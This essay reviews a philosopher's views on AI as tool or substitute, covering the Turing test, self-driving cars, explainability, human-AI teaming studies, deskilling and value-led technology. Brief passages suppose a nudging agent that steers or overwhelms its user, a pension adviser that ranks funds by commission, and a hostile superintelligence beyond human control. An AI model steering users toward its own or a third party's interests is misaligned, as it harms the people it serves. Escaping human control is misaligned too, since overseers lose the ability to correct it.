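In early 2022, Suzuki judged that AI would struggle to pass the Turing test because natural conversation was still an obstacle. That judgement is now out of date. In a study published in March 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a humanlike character, people picked it as the human 73% of the time. The conversations were short, and the model did much worse without those instructions.

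His explanation of the obstacle holds up better. He suggested that AI does well at tasks whose conditions and goals people can state clearly, perhaps because engineers can then write an evaluation function, a formula that scores how well the system is doing. Conversation, unlike chess, has no obvious evaluation function, so developers asked people which of two answers they preferred, trained another network to predict their choices, and used its predictions as the score. Suzuki was right that the missing score mattered, but a machine could learn to provide it. This also supports his idea that networks might learn standards from cases even when people can't write those standards down as rules.

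Driving is a more mixed case. Suzuki said that AI played racing games far better than people but couldn't handle unexpected situations on real roads as well as a human driver. He thought driving might be one of the tasks that would be hard for AI to take over. By 2025, however, Alphabet's Waymo was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

But the exceptions kept coming. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. That same month, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and many Waymo cars stopped, some of them waiting for remote staff to confirm what they should do. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, so the cars may not have been more dangerous overall, but these incidents show that the frame problem had become a matter of how often a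 car fails and who helps it when it does.

In 2023, Suzuki described AI systems as each specialised for a particular task. That is no longer true of work on a computer, where one model can now write software, interpret images, answer legal questions and operate other programs for hours at a time. It perceives, decides and acts across many kinds of task, which is how Suzuki defines general intelligence. But he was comparing AI with animals, and even a rat has to control its body, find food and avoid predators. A model running on a server does none of this, so his description still holds for those tasks.

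The proofs of major theorems mostly fit Suzuki's explanation, though they might look like the strongest evidence against him. A proof has a clear goal, and once someone has written it in a formal language, a computer can check every step. A system can therefore try many approaches and learn which ones succeed. But the proofs raise a difficulty for his view that current methods are effective only when a task is not open-ended. Nobody can list in advance the ideas that a new proof will need, so a task with a clear goal can still be open-ended.

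Suzuki also asks whether anyone could build human-like AI without massive trial and error, and this challenge remains. Today's language models don't show that anyone could, because they train on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes and then practise on huge numbers of problems. Children learn to talk from far less. One could reply that evolution did the trial and error for them, but then machines and children would differ more in when the trial and error happens than in how much they need.

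In his 2025 talk on the state of the field, Suzuki asks again whether current AI raises any new philosophical questions. One may come from the order in which machines acquired their abilities. Harnad and Dreyfus would have expected a machine to need some contact with the world before it could talk sensibly about it. Language models learned to talk first, so philosophers now have to decide how much their fluency reveals about what they understand.

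## AI as a substitute for people or as a tool

People can use a machine without first settling whether it understands anything. In his preface to *人工知能とどうつきあうか*, Suzuki asks how people should get along with AI if they want better lives and a better society. This is one of the questions he places between AI's immediate problems and remote ones such as superintelligence (AI with better general intelligence than any person). In an interview in JST's magazine, he says he is thinking about what AI will and won't be able to do over the next ten to twenty years.

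Suzuki begins with a disagreement about how to judge the AI of the time, which was powerful but specialised. On one view, researchers were trying to build a machine that can take a person's place and had so far failed. On the other, they were trying to make useful tools and had largely succeeded. Suzuki accepts both descriptions but thinks it is more useful, for the time being, to see AI as a tool.

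### Three relations between people and AI

In his final report on the 2018–2022 project, Suzuki distinguishes three things AI could be:

- A full substitute would replace a person's intelligence altogether. It would need general intelligence, and Suzuki thought nobody would build one soon.
- A partial substitute takes over one part of what people do. His examples are self-driving cars and systems that diagnose disease from medical images.
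- A complement extends what a person can do, as a telescope extends sight. His example is a supermarket manager who used to set prices from experience and a few figures, and can now plan for each branch using an analysis of every branch's sales.

A partial substitute doesn't have to work the way people do, and may do better because it works differently.

The distinction is less clear than the examples suggest, because the same system can complement one person and substitute for another. The sales software extends what the manager can do, but it may also replace an analyst at head office. Takashi Shibata, one of six colleagues Suzuki planned to include in the volume, pointed out that people usually talk about "extension" and "substitution" together and tend to confuse them, assuming that a machine that takes over a task has extended human ability. A dishwasher, for example, gives its owner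 more free time but doesn't make her better at washing dishes.

### Why a specialised system might be more useful

Suzuki also argues for preferring specialised systems. Like animals, AI systems have limited memory and computing speed, which limits how well they can perform. A general system has to spread these resources over many tasks, and will probably do each about as well as a person. A specialised system can come close to ideal performance on a single task. People can already do things at a human level, so a specialised system adds more to what they can do.

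The argument has two weak points. Even a system no better than a person could be very useful if it were cheaper, faster or available at night, which is why employers are interested in one. The argument also assumes that a system that does more tasks will do each of them less well. That was reasonable in 2022, but language models have since become the best available systems for many kinds of writing, translation and programming while also becoming more general, partly because what a model learns from one kind of text helps it with others. Suzuki's argument still holds where a narrow system has a clear lead, as in chess, but it no longer supports a general preference for narrow systems.

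### Unfamiliar mistakes

A system that works differently from people will also make different mistakes. Suzuki cites adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network get them wrong. Uehara, in *The Future of the Trilogy of Artificial Intelligence, Science, and Humans*, describes a photograph of a panda with very faint noise added. People can't see any difference, but the network classifies the animal as a sheep with more than 80% confidence. Suzuki concludes that such failures are always possible when a machine's method differs from ours, however well it performs overall. A high average score is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for a machine than for a person, whose weak spots we mostly know.

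One response is explainable AI, which tries to give reasons for a system's outputs that people can follow. Suzuki warns that the easier an explanation is to understand, the further it may depart from what the system did. In the invented formula for beauty from the discussion of uncodifiability, warm colours improve a cheerful painting and spoil a sombre one. "It scored badly because of the warm colours" is a clear explanation of the sombre painting's score, but anyone who applied it to the cheerful painting would get the wrong answer. A faithful explanation has to include how colour and subject interact. For a network with millions of connections, it might have to cover so many interactions that nobody could follow it.

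Uehara adds that it is hard to check whether an explanation gives the real reason. If researchers use a second AI system to check the first, they then need a way to check the second. He also quotes the American defence research agency DARPA, which found that the most accurate methods were usually the hardest to explain.

However, he points out that people are black boxes too. Research on the Higgs boson had about 3,000 authors, none of whom understood all of it. They relied on one another without inspecting anyone's brain. This is a good reply to anyone who refuses to use a system until they can see how it works. The comparison is less reassuring about unfamiliar mistakes, because physicists know roughly how their colleagues go wrong and can question them when something looks odd.

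### Nudges, doctors and patients

Complements have problems of their own. Suzuki imagines a nudging agent, software that steers people's choices without forbidding any of them. It might show someone all her options and help her imagine the consequences of each. But it might also erode her autonomy by pushing her in a particular direction, or give her so much information that she decides badly.

Some steering is hard to avoid, since software that lists options has to put one of them first. Autonomy probably depends on who chose the order, and whether the user can see the reasons for it and change it. A pension adviser that ranks funds by the user's stated priorities leaves her more in control than one that ranks them by the commission they pay, even if both recommend the same fund.

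In medicine, Suzuki would have AI read the images and the doctor choose the treatment in light of what the patient wants. Choosing a treatment lacks the fairly clear goal that reading a scan has, and he thinks a machine left to choose one would run into something like the frame problem.

In a discussion in the same issue of JST's magazine, the physician Seiji Bito gives reasons both to support this division and to doubt that it is clear-cut. He says that patients' wishes change during treatment, and that someone who agreed to life-prolonging care may feel differently after experiencing it. He worries that AI will present the medically correct answer without regard for the person's feelings or circumstances.

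But Bito also describes a step between reading a scan and making a choice, when he has to tell the patient what a radiologist found in a brain scan. The patient is very worried if he says there are many tiny strokes, but accepts the result if he says the brain is normal for the patient's age. Both descriptions could fit the same scan, so whoever words the result is already influencing the decision. If AI writes the report that the patient reads, Suzuki's division of labour has partly failed before the doctor says anything.

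### Do people and AI do better together?

Suzuki expected that a good combination of people and AI would outperform either alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. They tended to do worse than the better of the two when the task was to make a decision, and did better when it was to create something.

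How well people and AI did together also depended on which was better to begin with. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, AI 73% and the two together only 69%.

A little arithmetic helps to explain this. Suppose AI is right with probability *a*, and a person checks its answers. She corrects a fraction *c* of its mistakes and spoils a fraction *s* of its right answers. Their combined accuracy is

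*a* + *c*(1 − *a*) − *sa*.

This is higher than *a* only if *c*(1 − *a*) is greater than *sa*. If AI is right 90% of the time, *c* has to be more than nine times *s*. A person who wrongly overrules 5% of its good answers would have to catch more than 45% of its mistakes to improve on the AI alone. As AI improves, the person has to become more discerning to add anything.

This makes AI's unfamiliar mistakes look less bad. If people and AI always went wrong on the same cases, checking would be pointless. Because their mistakes differ, they can do better together, provided the person can tell which answers to distrust.

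Results from medical trials are also mixed. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave fifty doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored only slightly higher than those with just their usual resources (76% against 74%), although GPT-4 alone did better than both groups.

A Swedish breast-screening trial called MASAI had a better result. AI sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest, and it marked suspicious areas. In 2025, the researchers reported that screening with AI found 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, with 44% less reading work. This strongly supports Suzuki's suggestion to use AI as a partial substitute in reading images. But the trial had no group whose scans were read by AI alone, so it doesn't show that the radiologists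 improved on the AI's reading.

Overall, the evidence supports a weaker claim than Suzuki's. People usually do better with AI than without it, but often worse than AI alone. There may still be good reasons to keep a person involved, such as responsibility or the patient's wishes, even when doing so doesn't improve accuracy.

### Does a tool extend its user's ability?

A tool can improve people's results while leaving them less able to work without it. Shigeru Uesugi, another of Suzuki's collaborators, studied this as a dilemma of reduced ability and overuse. Masayoshi Someya's group concluded that technology can reduce people's abilities as well as extend them. In *AI Ethics*, Satoshi Kurihara (2026) warns that people who rely too much on AI will think less well for themselves, though he presents this as a concern and not a finding.

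Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before the change and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, so beginners failing to learn doesn't explain the drop. But patients weren't randomly assigned, and those examined without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones, so the study is suggestive but not conclusive.

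*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, reports a small randomised experiment in which 52 software developers completed tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, and did not complete the tasks significantly faster. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better on the quiz than those who simply had it write the code. How people use a tool therefore seems to matter, although the researchers didn't assign developers to use the assistant in these different ways.

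Losing a skill isn't always bad. Few people mind that calculators have made them worse at long division. The loss is more worrying in Suzuki's partnerships, because the doctor who is supposed to catch the machine's odd mistakes needs the skill she may be losing.

Suzuki reports that Tachibana and Uehara, in their work on virtue, proposed a stricter standard for what counts as extending a person. She must be able to explain her reasons, but she should also be able to adapt the ability to different situations, and it should fit reasonably well with virtues she acquired in traditional ways.

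Someone who is kind only when an app prompts her would fail, because she could give no reason of her own. Someone who practised difficult conversations in virtual reality, and later handled a real one well without help, could pass. Suzuki warns that the same technology could train soldiers to attack without hesitation. Such a soldier might explain his reasons and adapt to circumstances, so he would fail mainly on the last condition, because the ability conflicts with compassion. That condition rules him out only if he had some compassion to begin with.

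Tachibana and Uehara also set out safeguards for such training. Participants should know its methods and aims and consent to it, its content should respect different moral outlooks, and there should be some way to undo its effects. This last safeguard may be the hardest to provide, since a person whose character has changed may no longer want to change back.

### Tools that act on their own

In his preface, Suzuki uses "substitute" and "agent" interchangeably for one view of AI, and "complement" and "tool" for the other. His examples of tools include fire, cars and mobile phones, none of which takes an instruction in ordinary language and spends hours deciding how to carry it out.

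Present-day AI agents can both complement people and substitute for them. A programmer can ask one to fix a fault, and it will search the code, try several repairs and test them. It extends what she can do, but it also does work that she might have given to a junior colleague. Suzuki's distinctions between agents and tools and between substitutes and complements don't match in this case, because the system is both an agent and a tool.

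Asa Ito, in *AI時代の自律と依存* (2023) ("Autonomy and dependence in the age of AI"), argues that we should stop asking whether AI is a tool or something like a person, because it is both. People control it as they would a tool, but it also goes beyond their control, as another person does. She compares it to livestock and crops, which farmers breed and feed for a purpose but which also fall ill and die in ways farmers don't control.

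The comparison suggests keeping Suzuki's distinction but basing it on which decisions people leave to the AI. A farmer decides which field the cattle graze in, but not every step they take. People using an AI agent likewise have to decide which choices to keep for themselves. A programmer who lets the agent choose how to test a repair, but not whether to release the result to customers, is still using it largely as a tool. If she approves whatever it proposes without looking, the same software has become a substitute for her.

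### Technology led by values

Engineers usually start with a goal and look for a way to achieve it, but Suzuki wants people to ask first which goals are worth having. He says technology lets people do more, but that this isn't always good for them, as with the nudging agent that overwhelms its user with information. He therefore calls for technology led by values, in which people work out what sort of society and life they want and then develop AI that helps them achieve it.

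He connects this with well-being, the philosophical study of what makes a life go well. These philosophers have mostly analysed the concept and said less about what improves people's lives, while AI ethicists have mostly dealt with particular harms. Suzuki thinks both have neglected the larger question of whether information technology makes life better. One of his few concrete suggestions is that the technology could help people feel closer to others who live far away. He wants engineers, humanities scholars and the public to work on the question together, but doesn't explain how they should settle disagreements or what would make a company follow their advice when another product would earn more.

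In *100年後の世界*, Suzuki uses science-fiction films to ask a general audience the same question. Its topics include genetic engineering, cyborgs, AI and virtual reality, according to the description in JST's magazine. Films suit this purpose because they can show people living with a technology before it exists, and viewers can then ask whether they would want that life.

Deciding what to build should include deciding what not to build, but Suzuki says little about this. In his preface, he reports the argument that people could not control a hostile superintelligence and so should not do research that might lead to one. He neither accepts nor rejects it, because the book is about other problems. In the interview, he calls AI domination a rather distant prospect and says more of the important problems come before it.

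That choice was defensible in 2023, when many people were discussing superintelligence and few were asking what AI tools were for, but it is harder to defend now. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does more of the work of building its successors. The signatories evidently think the problem falls within Suzuki's ten to twenty years.

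His own ideas could support such a call. If specialised tools provide most of what people want from AI, people would lose little by developing general systems more slowly. But many of the most useful tools now come from general systems, so slowing down would mean giving up some benefits, and people would have to decide whether the added safety was worth it.
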